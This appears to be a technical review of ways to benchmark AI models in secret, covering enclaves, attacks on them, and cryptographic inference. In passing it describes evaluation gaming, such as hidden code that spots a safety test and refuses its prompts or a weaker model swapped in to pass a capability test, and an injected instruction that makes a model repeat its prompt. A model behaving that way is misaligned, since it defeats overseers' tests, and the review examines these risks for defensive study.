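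A GPU enclave avoids most of both overheads because it does the arithmetic on the GPU and encrypts only the traffic in and out. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead of a production version on GPUs to be "as small as 5×", but they do not show how they got that number, and it is far above the slowdown of less than 1% that Hazy Research measured on one H100. On a GPU as fast as the L40S, a fivefold slowdown would lengthen the 82-minute test to about seven hours, which most evaluators could accept.

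### When each side's code is also secret

The protocol already requires the developer to run hidden code on its weights, because evaluators show their test code only to the regulator. The pseudocode does not check what R contains, so if the test code copied a block of weights into R, the enclave would sign R and publish it in the log. The developer therefore relies on the regulator to have read the code carefully.

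The developer of a frontier model also has code to hide, because the program that runs the model reveals its architecture. So each side has to approve a program it can't fully read. Trask and colleagues propose a procedure for this, built on PySyft, an open-source tool for computing on other people's private data.

The developer first uploads a mock model with the same interface as the real one, and the evaluator can upload mock questions. Each side uses the other's mock to write and debug its own code. The parties can skip this step if they both use a standard interface. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial of this process by OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The researcher wrote the test using mocks and submitted it with policies on its inputs, outputs and running conditions. Staff on both sides then reviewed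 and signed the code without seeing the data. They could read all of the code, including the model's architecture, which was already public.

Testing the benchmark code with a mock model will expose crashes, but probably not bad marking. In the Cambridge experiment, answers that the marking code could not read lowered the MMLU score by six points. A mock model that returned a neat A, B, C or D would not have revealed this, and an evaluator who receives only a percentage would not find out afterwards. The agreed output should therefore include a count of unreadable answers.

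Once the code is ready, each side uploads it to the enclave with the secret parts redacted. The enclave sends the redacted version to the other side and runs nothing until both approve. The parties also agree on who will receive the result. Whoever launched the enclave can shut it down but has no other special power.

The blacked-out parts may call only functions on an approved list. Trask and colleagues reason that any program breaks down into steps too elementary to be secret. A language model is largely a long series of additions and multiplications from public libraries such as PyTorch, and the trade secret is how the developer arranges them. If none of the approved functions can send data out of the enclave, neither can a program built only from them. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden code against the list and attests to the result. Google did not manage this with Gemini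 because rewriting its inference code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering.

### Whether an approved list is enough

The approved list blocks obvious leaks, such as network connections, but it does not control what the code returns as its result. Hidden marking code could use only approved arithmetic to add zero to every weight, then return the unchanged weights as its "score". The enclave would deliver them to the evaluator.

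The parties can prevent this with a short public program at the exit that lets out only a result in an agreed form. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a proposal for checking private data with an AI model in an enclave, applies the same idea to filters that the other party cannot read. Such a filter has read-only access and can return only a limited amount of data, and a fixed exit program can limit the output to one bit per run whatever happens inside. In the running example, the number of correct answers has 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits. The weights come to more than a trillion bits, so an evaluator would need over 100 billion runs to smuggle them out in scores. The developer's hidden code could also send a message through the score by deliberately getting certain questions wrong, but ten bits would carry only about one word of the question set.

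A limit on size works less well when the evaluator wants a detailed report. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, track the secret data itself. They designed their system for people who write new code while already working on someone else's private data. Every piece of data has one of five sensitivity labels, and the output of an operation takes the most sensitive label among its inputs:

l_out = max(l_1, …, l_k)

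Adding zero to a weight gives a number with the same sensitivity label as the weight. Only data with the lowest label may leave the enclave, and it must leave through a single exit. A label can be lowered only by functions that the parties have approved in advance, such as one that anonymises text or one that adds random noise to statistics.

The approved release functions then become the weak point, because hidden code can prepare its data before calling them. For instance, it could set every value in a batch to zero except one, and the average would reveal that value. Bing and colleagues' scheme also requires random noise to be added to averages before release. The noise obscures the leaked value but also makes a legitimate score less exact.

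The data owner cannot read the other party's operations, so the system also records each one, puts a hash of the whole record into the attestation report and produces a zero-knowledge proof that every step complied with the labels. Compared with running in an ordinary enclave, fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on new examples, took about 4.5% longer with 1,000 examples and less than 1% longer with 10,000, because the fixed overhead was spread over more work. Data analysis took up to 17% longer. These slowdowns add to the enclave's own overhead.

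The list can also be wrong. Some functions in machine-learning libraries save files, and some load stored objects that can contain runnable code. NEAR AI's attacker used a weakness of this kind in SGLang. Python also lets a program look up a function by name while it runs, so a checker that reads only the visible calls could miss a forbidden one. A short list of arithmetic operations is the easiest to defend, but developers write their own low-level code to make large models run faster.

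Hidden code can also leak information through how long it runs. The operator of the machine can see when the enclave is busy, even if it can't read the data. If the developer also operates the machine, its inference code could spend longer on questions about a certain topic, using only approved arithmetic. Releasing the result at a fixed time would not hide this pattern in the GPU's activity during the run. To remove it, the parties would have to pad the processing time of every question to match the longest.

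An approved list also does not ensure an honest evaluation, because hidden inference code could recognise a safety test and refuse every prompt that looks like part of it, without sending any data anywhere. The check in the third program helps if the hash covers the code as well as the weights, because the developer then has to serve users with the same code. It does not help if that code behaves differently whenever a prompt resembles a test.

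The restriction is necessary but not sufficient. It makes crude theft of the questions or weights much harder, provided that the list is sound and a public program controls what leaves the enclave. But small amounts of information can still leak through timing, and the evaluator has no evidence that the hidden code runs the model normally.

### Separating the code or inspecting it

Another approach is to keep hidden code away from secrets it does not need. The marking code needs the model's answers but not the weights. An ordinary confidential virtual machine does not enforce this separation, because it protects the programs and data inside it from the cloud operator but not from one another.

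*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) puts each party's code in a separate sandbox inside the same virtual machine. A manifest lists the parties, their programs, the channels between the programs and the permitted outputs. The parties agree on the manifest in advance, and it becomes part of the attestation evidence, so nobody can change it during the run. For a benchmark, the manifest could let questions go to the model, answers go to the marking program and a score leave the virtual machine. The marking program could not copy the model's weights, because no channel would connect it to them.

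Thijsman and colleagues find this separation missing in two commercial products. Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms control what crosses the outer boundary, but the programs inside appear to be able to see one another's data, and the participants can vote to change the rules. Cocos AI's manifest lists the programs and datasets but not how data may move between them. Thijsman and colleagues' own prototype, which ran on AMD processors, slowed programs by anywhere from a negligible amount to about twofold, depending on how irregularly they read memory. Testing a large model would require the same separation for code that drives a GPU.

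*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) keeps the code hidden and has a second enclave inspect it. The developer gives its source code to an open-source inspection program, which runs tools such as security scanners, formal proof checkers or an AI reviewer, and signs their verdicts together with a hash of the source. Another enclave compiles the same source and signs the source hash together with the measurement of the compiled program. An evaluator can then check that the two source hashes match, that the build settings match, and that the measurement equals that of the running enclave. If all three checks pass, the verdicts apply to the running program, and the evaluator has not had to see its code.

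A signed verdict is only as reliable as the inspection tool. For example, if a tool tests a program on random inputs and finds no fault, the verdict shows only that it found none in that session. The developer can also run many inspections and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises the party relying on the verdicts to name the required inspections and settings in advance. The design can also certify benchmark scores by treating the weights as the hidden file and the score as the verdict, and the same cautions apply. The prototype runs inside an Intel SGX enclave and only checks Python scripts for syntax errors and common security faults.

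### Chaining attested steps

Each of these designs links signed records by their hashes. In *Attestable Audits*, the preparation record and the test record both contain the hash of M_q, so a reader can trace a score back to the full model. Adding an inspection of the developer's code, or a second evaluator, would require designing new messages and working out again who has to trust whom.

*Cove* (2026) replaces these custom protocols with a framework of reusable steps, each an attested computation that passes its result to the next. It describes three uses of increasing complexity: serving a model with attested capabilities, running a confidential benchmark, and letting two parties verify each other's capability claims. The framework is open source and runs on Intel TDX through dstack, software that several private-inference services also use. So far its developers have demonstrated the benchmark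 workflow from start to finish.

*Dstack* (2025) describes a system in which packaged programs can move between enclaves from different manufacturers, so the steps in a chain of this kind need not all run on one manufacturer's hardware. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, control which code an application may run, so the parties can see who authorised a change. The chain still depends on dstack being sound.

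A longer chain also has more records that can become invalid later. When a chip manufacturer finds a flaw, it can revoke the affected firmware, and any record signed under that firmware then stops passing the checks. Imamura notes that someone must then rerun the computation on repaired hardware. If the invalid record came from the preparation step, every later step that cites it needs a new record too. The evaluator and the developer may therefore have to supply their secrets again months after the test, so both need to keep the exact files whose hashes are in the log.

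## Attacks on enclaves and the parties their users must trust

A signed record from an enclave is only as reliable as the chip that signed it. Anyone relying on an enclave's score therefore needs to know who could make the chip sign a false record and who could read the questions or the weights while the chip holds them.

### Who could cheat alone and who would need help

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's protection, so a user who thinks collusion is unlikely can rely on the enclave. The table applies this reasoning to a secret test, assuming the hardware has no flaws.

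| Party | What it could do alone | What it could do with help |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sign reports for false machines, or records of tests that never ran | Read the questions and the weights, if someone who controls the network sends them to a false machine |
| Cloud operator | Stop the test, watch its timing, choose the firmware around it | Read both secrets, with the chip maker or the attestation service |
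| Attestation service | Approve a machine that should fail the checks | Read both secrets, with whoever routes the connection |
| Authors and builders of the software | Hide a way out for the data, if nobody reads the code and rebuilds it | Carry the data away unnoticed, with the cloud operator |
| Technician with physical access | Switch the machine off or damage it | Use the physical attacks below, with an administrator who controls the machine's software |
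| Whoever launches the enclave | Switch it off | Nothing more from this role |

Forging a score takes less collusion than stealing the secrets. MIRI's essay on enclaves points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for any software without having the chip. A dishonest chip maker could therefore sign a record that gives a model 91% on a test that never took place. The evaluator would know it had never sent its questions, but other readers would see a valid record. To read the questions, the chip maker would also need someone to divert the evaluator's connection.

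The collusion argument also assumes that the parties are separate companies. Google filled several of these roles in the 2026 Gemini tests, so the evaluator could not count on those parties to check one another.

A cloud operator might be able to compromise an enclave without the chip maker's help. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that Google publishes the boot firmware for its confidential virtual machines but not the firmware's source code. The host also gives each virtual machine configuration tables containing small programs that the machine's operating system runs, and Google publishes no signed values to check the tables against. An attack called BadAML used such tables to reach a machine's private memory, and the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced it on AMD hardware. The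 engineer concludes that Google could plant a backdoor by either route, but does not allege that it has.

A government could also force the parties to collude. The essay mentions US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The engineer suggests that letters to a cloud operator and a chip maker could together defeat an enclave's protections, but acknowledges speculating that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell. An order for signing keys would probably also need a stronger legal instrument than a demand for records.

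### Why it matters who runs the machine

An attestation report shows what software a machine loaded, but not where the machine is or who owns it. The Ritual engineer could boot Google's published firmware on a computer in a basement, and the report would look the same as one from a Google data centre. Some services close this gap by adding the operator's own signature. They include Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Nitro and Google's Confidential Space, which hosted the Gemini tests.

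If the developer runs the machine, it has unlimited physical access to the hardware that protects the test questions, and it is the party most likely to benefit from seeing them. An evaluator running the machine would have the same access to the hardware that protects the model's weights. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on current servers using parts that cost only $159. Neither party should therefore accept the other as host without further safeguards.

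Most published attacks also become harder in a guarded data centre. The Ritual essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. An outsider would have to get equipment past these controls, install it on a live server and collect the data, and each step involves people who might notice or talk. De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways around the guards, including dishonest staff or contractors, tampering with a server before delivery, and a government order for access.

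### Attacks that need physical access

The first enclaves, on personal computers, protected up to 512 megabytes of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel raised the limit to a terabyte on servers by using a simpler form of encryption. The same data at the same address now always gives the same encrypted value, so someone who can watch the memory traffic learns to recognise values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as the main common cause of two of the 2025 attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Server enclaves also do not check that memory holds the latest value, which the 2026 attack DDRop exploits.

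| Attack | What the attacker needed | Chips | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | Under $10 of equipment, with physical access or control of certain firmware | AMD | Forged reports, backdoors in protected machines |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | A $50 device and an older server with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, AMD | Read data on Intel, forged reports on AMD |
| WireTap, 2025 | Under $1,000 and 45 minutes, DDR4 memory | Intel SGX | Stole the key that signs reports |
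| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 and about 15 minutes, current DDR5 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD | Stole report-signing keys on Intel, other secret keys on both |
| DDRop, 2026 | $159 of parts, one short visit, control of the server's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD | Read memory and forged reports on TDX |

TEE.fail is the most worrying of the 2025 attacks for AI testing because it worked on a fully updated Intel server. With a key stolen in the attack, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report for any software on any computer. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA report as their own, which let them run GPU work without protection and still pass NVIDIA's checks. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment would cost about $170,000.

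WireTap and Battering RAM were narrower attacks. The forum post *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications* quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that they could not decrypt arbitrary memory, although the stolen key let them pose as a genuine enclave. Battering RAM does not directly affect DDR5 servers or TDX, according to the test-equipment company Keysight (2025).

TEE.fail only observes data, whereas DDRop makes the processor read old data as if it were current. After the physical visit, the attacker works entirely through software. In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues read the memory of another customer's virtual machine and then restored the original contents, so its owner would see nothing wrong. A stronger optional mode prevents this, but in both modes the team could start its own virtual machine and give it the measurement of a trusted one. An evaluator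 who requires the stronger mode could therefore still receive a forged attestation report.

Intel and AMD mostly reply that their enclaves do not promise to prevent such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement to that effect, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption, so current chips will remain vulnerable.

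AMD has nevertheless released fixes for some attacks of this kind. It issued firmware updates against BadRAM, which an attacker could sometimes carry out without touching the machine. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates, dated December 2025, for a physical attack that AMD calls out of scope.

### Attacks that a host can run from software

AMD's published threat model assumes that the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware may be hostile, so AMD accepts responsibility for attacks through them. Several recent attacks of this kind target server startup, when the chip's security processor fills in a table recording who owns each part of memory. An attacker who prevents this can turn off protections that still appear active to the rest of the system.

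| Attack | What the host had to control | What it achieved | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | Memory writes during start-up | Undermined the ownership table | Fixes released |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Read and changed memory, forged reports | Updates for Zen 3, 4 and 5 chips |
| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a plug-in device | Read and changed memory, forged reports | Security firmware in August, platform firmware due in December |
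| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | Recovered processor contents, including a disk-encryption key | Microcode in August, platform firmware due in November |

The Fabricked attack always worked and needed no physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers tested Mior on one Zen 5 processor and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable. *Mior* (2026), their own account, calls the attack software-only, but the attack needs a device such as a graphics card in the server.

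Skyfall is weaker evidence of a practical threat because, to recover the disk key, the researchers changed the victim's operating system so that it paused while the processor held the key. They say a real attacker could reach the same point by stepping the machine forward a little at a time.

Three of these four attacks corrupt the same table at start-up, and Mior worked despite the fix for Fabricked, so more flaws of this type seem likely. The signed report includes the firmware version, so an evaluator can require one that fixes the known flaws. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only way to extract the seed behind the report-signing key from AMD's third-generation EPYC chips. An attacker with that seed could sign reports as an up-to-date chip, which would defeat the version check.

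Intel's chips have had software attacks too. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists two from 2024 that affected TDX, TDXdown and Heckler. An evaluator who picks Intel in 2026 to avoid the AMD start-up flaws still has to worry about DDRop and TEE.fail, and so about who has physical access to the server.

### What a leak does and what a forgery does

An attack that only exposes data leaves the current score correct, because the model still answers the real questions and the marking code still works as agreed. The evaluator gets no warning that someone has copied the test. The harm comes later, when future models are trained on the copied test.

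An attack on the main processor's memory can also capture the weights on their way to the GPU, unless only the GPU decrypts them. Patterns in encrypted memory can reveal weights too. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights this way.

Memory access patterns may also reveal something about the questions. Researchers built TDXRay, a tool that lets the host of a TDX machine trace which parts of memory the machine uses. A language model's software looks up each piece of text in a table, so a trace might help someone guess the prompt's contents. AMD, in a document also titled *TDXRay*, treats side channels of this type as known and out of scope, and advises developers to write code whose memory use does not depend on secrets.

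A forged attestation does more damage than an attack that only exposes secrets, because it also compromises the score. It lets an ordinary computer pass every check, so the evaluator sends that computer the questions and the developer's key service sends it the key to the weights. Whoever runs the computer can then read both and report any score. A dishonest developer could get the questions and a flattering score, while a dishonest evaluator could get the weights.

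Guarding the real server does not prevent this, since the attacker can steal a key from another machine at home, so the evaluator has to know which chip signed the report. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from processors that the parties know are in secure places, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for machines.

Even a genuine attestation report may not show which server is receiving the questions. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a client's connection from the server it had checked to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's system for WhatsApp. Trask and colleagues also tie the connection to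 the report, using a key inside the report, so anyone reusing their design should test it against this attack.

A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures that Intel and AMD use for their attestation reports, letting its owner forge a report without stealing a key from any chip. An eavesdropper could also record a question set sent today under the usual public-key encryption and read it once such a computer exists. For questions that must stay secret for years, this is a reason to use the post-quantum standards that the US government has published, which are meant to resist these attacks.

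### How deployed services have failed

The break-ins Miller describes did not involve broken chips. Besides the NEAR AI attack, Miller's review covers Phala, which sells access to models that run only in enclaves. HD Moore, a security researcher, planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala.

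Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Someone had reported similar problems at Phala before. OpenRouter had been Phala's main source of traffic, at 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, but sent none after 11 November.

KTibow, the researcher who reported the header that lets an insider read answers from Venice's service, also says that Venice or Phala could add an instruction to a conversation telling the model to repeat everything before it. An insider could use both weaknesses to steal a benchmark by making the model repeat each question in its answer and then reading the answer.

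Miller knows of no private-inference provider with a bug bounty that covers this software. An evaluator should therefore check the configuration of the actual server, including anything outside the enclave that handles prompts, before worrying about interposers. But these incidents probably make the chips look safer by comparison than they are, because an attack such as DDRop can leave no trace for the victim to report.

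### Whether rivals could accept these assumptions

A commercial developer and an evaluator usually want to keep doing business, so the risk of exposure restrains them. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing before moving to Apple, argues in a passage quoted in the Ritual essay that the technology exists for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Glaze thinks it is a mistake to use confidential computing to avoid having to trust the host, and relies instead on the fact that a single whistleblower could ruin a cloud business.

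That argument is much weaker between rival states. In MIRI's essay, Gloria Z points out that a state under inspection would have physical possession of its own chips, influence over manufacturers and large intelligence services. The author thinks relying only on chip makers from one country would probably be unacceptable. The author expects years of testing to bring the physical and side-channel attacks under control, and sees the chip keys as the harder problem because a few manufacturers create them.

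One response is to open the hardware to inspection. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security chips, and researchers are working on chips that derive their keys from tiny physical variations in each chip instead of storing them. But the Ritual essay describes one such signing chip as a four-year programme. A published design also does not show that the factory followed it.

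Another reply is to run the same test on several makers' chips, although, as the Ritual essay also notes, this helps scores and harms secrecy. Suppose an attacker has a chance p of breaking each of N platforms, independently. The attacker must break all of them to forge matching scores, but only one to steal the secrets:

chance of a forged score = p^N

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each platform has a 5% chance of being compromised, using three platforms lowers the chance of a forged score to about 0.01% but raises the chance of a leak from 5% to about 14%. The actual reduction in forgery risk would be smaller because the platforms are not independent. TEE.fail affected Intel, AMD and NVIDIA systems, and a single host could attack all three machines. Honest runs must also agree closely enough for a forgery to be detectable, so the parties would need to fix how the model samples its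 answers.

Splitting each secret between the platforms, so that no platform holds a whole secret, would avoid the trade-off but make the computation much slower. Without splitting, a test for a dangerous ability might justify several platforms, because the score matters most, while a developer with valuable weights would prefer a single platform.

A neutral host protects against physical attacks better than against governments. Intel has published a scheme that lets any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a given processor, but the tools were not ready when the Ritual engineer wrote the essay, and AMD had announced nothing similar. When a reader asked whether the essay's advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the engineer answered that a guarded data centre provides the physical protection that enclaves lack, but agreed that governments remain a problem. All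 three companies, like Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, are American, so a Chinese developer, for example, would have little reason to regard them as neutral.

The parties could instead guard the machine together. A benchmark run may take only hours, so staff from both sides could inspect the server, watch it throughout and destroy its storage afterwards. A permanent service would need guarding for years. Guarding would not detect a device hidden in the server before delivery, so the parties would also want to buy several machines and choose one at random. Both would still have to trust the chip maker.

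## Running a model on encrypted questions

Enclaves require both parties to trust the chip maker and whoever guards the server. Two cryptographic methods avoid this, but both are far slower than an enclave. In secure multi-party computation, the parties split every number between them and compute together by exchanging messages, so neither sees the other's input. In fully homomorphic encryption, one party encrypts its data and the other computes on it without decrypting it.

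### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

Most multi-party computation uses secret sharing. To share a number between two parties, its owner picks a random number, gives it to one party, and gives the other the original number minus the random one. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so each share on its own is a random number. Real systems wrap at a large power of two, but the example here wraps at 100.

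Suppose the evaluator has turned its question into numbers, one of which is x = 7, and one of the developer's weights is w = 5. The evaluator keeps 61 as its share of x and sends the developer 46. These add up to 107, which is 7 modulo 100. The developer keeps 88 as its share of w and sends the evaluator 17. These add up to 105, which is 5 modulo 100.

The parties can add secrets without exchanging messages, because each one adds the shares it holds. The evaluator gets 61 + 17 = 78, and the developer gets 46 + 88 = 134, which wraps to 34. Together these make 112, which wraps to 12, the correct sum. Multiplying a secret by a number that both parties know also takes no messages, since each party multiplies its own share by that number.

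Multiplying two secrets is harder because part of the answer is the evaluator's share of x times the developer's share of w, and neither party has both shares. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which is three secret numbers a, b and c with c = ab, such as 2, 3 and 6. Someone prepares the triple before the test and gives each party a share of each number.

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of w.
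2. The parties send each other the results and add them up. Both now know that x − a = 5 and w − b = 2.
3. Since x = a + 5 and w = b + 2, the product xw equals ab + 5b + 2a + 10. Each party works out its share of this sum from its shares of a, b and c, and one of them adds the 10.

The result is 6 + 15 + 4 + 10 = 35.

| Number | Evaluator's share | Developer's share | Sum after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
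| x | 61 | 46 | 7 |
| w | 17 | 88 | 5 |
| a | 70 | 32 | 2 |
| b | 45 | 58 | 3 |
| c | 19 | 87 | 6 |
| x − a, opened to both | 91 | 14 | 5 |
| w − b, opened to both | 72 | 30 | 2 |
| xw | 94 | 41 | 35 |

The opened 5 and 2 reveal nothing because a and b are random, so x − a is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. Each mask can be used only once. If the same a masked two different secrets, the difference between the opened values would equal the difference between the secrets, as Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) point out in *FuseFSS*. A test therefore needs an enormous number of fresh random numbers. The parties can prepare triples of whole matrices, so that multiplying two matrices takes one exchange of messages instead of one for every pair of numbers.

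Many of the fastest systems assume a dealer who hands out this material and takes no further part. A dealer who knew b was 3 and saw the opened 2 would know the weight was 5, so the dealer must not collude with either side. The evaluator and the developer have opposing interests, so they are unlikely to collude with each other, but they would have to agree on a dealer or make the triples themselves with slower cryptography.

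### Why softmax is expensive

A language model alternates matrix multiplications with a few functions of other kinds. One of them is softmax, which turns a list of scores z into proportions that add up to one:

softmax(z)_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n))

Softmax takes exponentials and a division, but the parties can only add and multiply. They have to replace each function with several short formulas, each accurate over part of the range, and find out which one applies without learning the secret. Even checking whether a secret number is below a threshold is awkward, because a party can't tell the number's size from its own share. The parties have to compare the numbers bit by bit, in several rounds of messages.

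*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 systems for running language models and similar networks privately. It reports that softmax and the other non-linear functions take most of the time under cryptography, whereas matrix multiplications take most of it in ordinary computing.

Function secret sharing reduces the number of messages. To compare a secret value x, the parties reveal x + r, where r is a random mask, and each uses a key prepared in advance to compute its share of the result on its own. The keys are large and can be used only once. Ma and colleagues used this method to speed up Sigma, a 2024 system for two parties. On BERT-base, a small language model, the non-linear steps they targeted took 56% of Sigma's running time and 42% of the new system's.

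### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs no messages during the computation. The schemes are secure because they add a small random error, called noise, to everything they encrypt, but this noise grows during the computation and becomes a problem.

CKKS, the scheme most often used for language models, multiplies each number by a large scale before encrypting it, so that the noise affects only the last digits. With a scale of 1,000, it might store 7 as 7,003 and 5 as 5,002, and hide each by adding a random-looking quantity that only the key holder can remove. Adding the stored numbers gives 12,005, with noise of 5. Multiplying them gives 35,029,006, which becomes 35,029 after division by the scale, with noise of 29. Noise grows slowly with addition and faster with multiplication.

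Dividing by the scale also uses up part of the encrypted number's capacity for further multiplications. A step called bootstrapping restores this capacity without decrypting the number. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, call it the most computationally demanding component of CKKS. In TFHE, a scheme that encrypts one number at a time, bootstrapping also removes the accumulated noise. In CKKS the errors remain, so designers treat them like rounding errors and keep enough digits to tolerate them. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, measured one CKKS bootstrap at 18.8 milliseconds on an H100 GPU.

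CKKS can only add and multiply, so it has to approximate every non-linear function with a polynomial. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 approximates the exponential of x. At x = 1 it gives 2.67, close to the true 2.72, but at x = 5 it gives 39 instead of 148. Covering a wider range takes more terms, and so more multiplications and bootstraps. Large models make this worse because a few of their intermediate values are far bigger than the rest. Park and colleagues shrank these outliers without retraining the model, by putting extra tokens in front of the prompt and rotating the model's internal coordinates, which spreads a large value over many smaller ones.

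TFHE can evaluate any function by looking it up in an encrypted table, but it handles numbers one at a time, and a single table gives only about 11 bits of precision. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a softmax over 1,024 numbers took 44.1 seconds in CKKS, 57.9 seconds in TFHE, and 22.2 seconds when they used CKKS for the 1,024 exponentials and TFHE only for the single division. They split the table into segments to recover the lost precision.

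### Who holds what in a test

With multi-party computation, the evaluator and the developer each run a machine, and both the questions and the weights exist only as shares. With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts its questions and sends them to the developer, which runs its unencrypted model on them. The evaluator then decrypts and marks the answers. Either way, the weights never leave the developer's premises in readable form, and no machine holds readable copies of both the questions and the weights.

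The developer gives up some secrecy. These protocols generally assume that both sides know the model's architecture, which frontier developers seldom publish, and the evaluator sees every answer unless the parties also mark the answers under cryptography. The protocols also usually reveal the length of each question.

Systems that claim to be private often protect only one party. According to *HE-Guardrail* (2026), work on homomorphic encryption commonly considers only a server that tries to learn the client's prompt, though some systems also consider a client who tries to learn about the model. A system that lets the server see the weights can suit a secret test if the developer runs the server, but not if a cloud company does. The developer also needs a separate argument that the returned ciphertexts reveal nothing about its weights, because the noise in them depends on the computation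 that produced them.

Das and colleagues found that 49 of the 62 systems claim to protect both the input and the model. But 55 assume semi-honest parties, and only four allow for malicious ones. A semi-honest guarantee does not cover a developer that swaps in a different model, and the evaluator would see only plausible answers. The developer might use a stronger model to raise its benchmark score, or a weaker one to pass a test for dangerous abilities.

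Protocols built for malicious parties don't by themselves prevent a party from using the wrong weights. They force each party to carry out the steps correctly on whatever input it chose at the start, and the weights are one of those inputs. To rule out the wrong weights, the evaluator needs either a commitment to the weights and a proof of inference, or an enclave that hashes the weights as it loads them.

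The evaluator can also cheat by swapping in questions designed to extract information about the weights. The developer could not tell, because it can't read the questions.

### TRUCE, the first system for private benchmarking

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft Research India proposed using these methods for tests, which they called private benchmarking. They were partly worried about careless researchers, and cite a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed might have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by sending it through interfaces that did not rule out training on it. The data amounted to about 4.7 million test items.

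TRUCE is an open-source platform where model owners and dataset owners request tests from each other, and each test needs the consent of both. The parties choose whom to trust:

- the model's owner, who receives the questions through its ordinary interface
- the dataset's owner, who runs an open model itself
- a third party, who receives both the model and the questions
- an enclave
- nobody, in which case the parties use EzPC, Microsoft's software for multi-party computation, with Sigma as its protocol.

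Rajore and colleagues timed the last three options on Azure machines with H100 GPUs. The EzPC tests used one machine per party, linked by a fast 24-gigabit connection.

| Model and test set | Trusted third party, per question | Enclave, per question | EzPC, per question | EzPC traffic for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 1,821 questions | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 1,442 GB |
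| Llama-2-7B, 5,153 questions | 0.053 s | 0.054 s | 12.3 s | 198,997 GB |

The enclave slowed Llama-2-7B by about 1% and EzPC slowed it about 230-fold. The whole test would take under five minutes without encryption and nearly 18 hours with EzPC. Rajore and colleagues call this overhead tractable, and it is for this test, because the model predicts only the last word of each passage. But a model that writes long answers needs another pass for every token.

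The traffic is about 39 gigabytes per question, apparently not counting the one-time keys. Das and colleagues put Sigma's keys at 255 gigabytes or more per query for a model of this size. They classify Sigma's published times as covering only the online phase, which excludes the time a dealer takes to make and deliver the keys.

Rajore and colleagues also considered how an outsider could check the quality of a secret test. The owner commits to every question, and an auditor picks 100 at random and inspects them. If fewer than 95% of the questions are sound, the chance that all 100 pass is less than 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The audit reveals those 100 questions to the auditor, and the owner could still test the model on a different set unless they had to prove that the test used the committed questions.

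### Results for language models in 2025 and 2026

Published speeds are hard to compare. Das and colleagues looked at all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one pair with directly comparable results. The systems in every other pair differed in their assumptions about the parties, the model, the network, or whether they counted preparation time. By July 2026, when the audit stopped collecting papers, the largest model run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a size Sigma reached in 2024.

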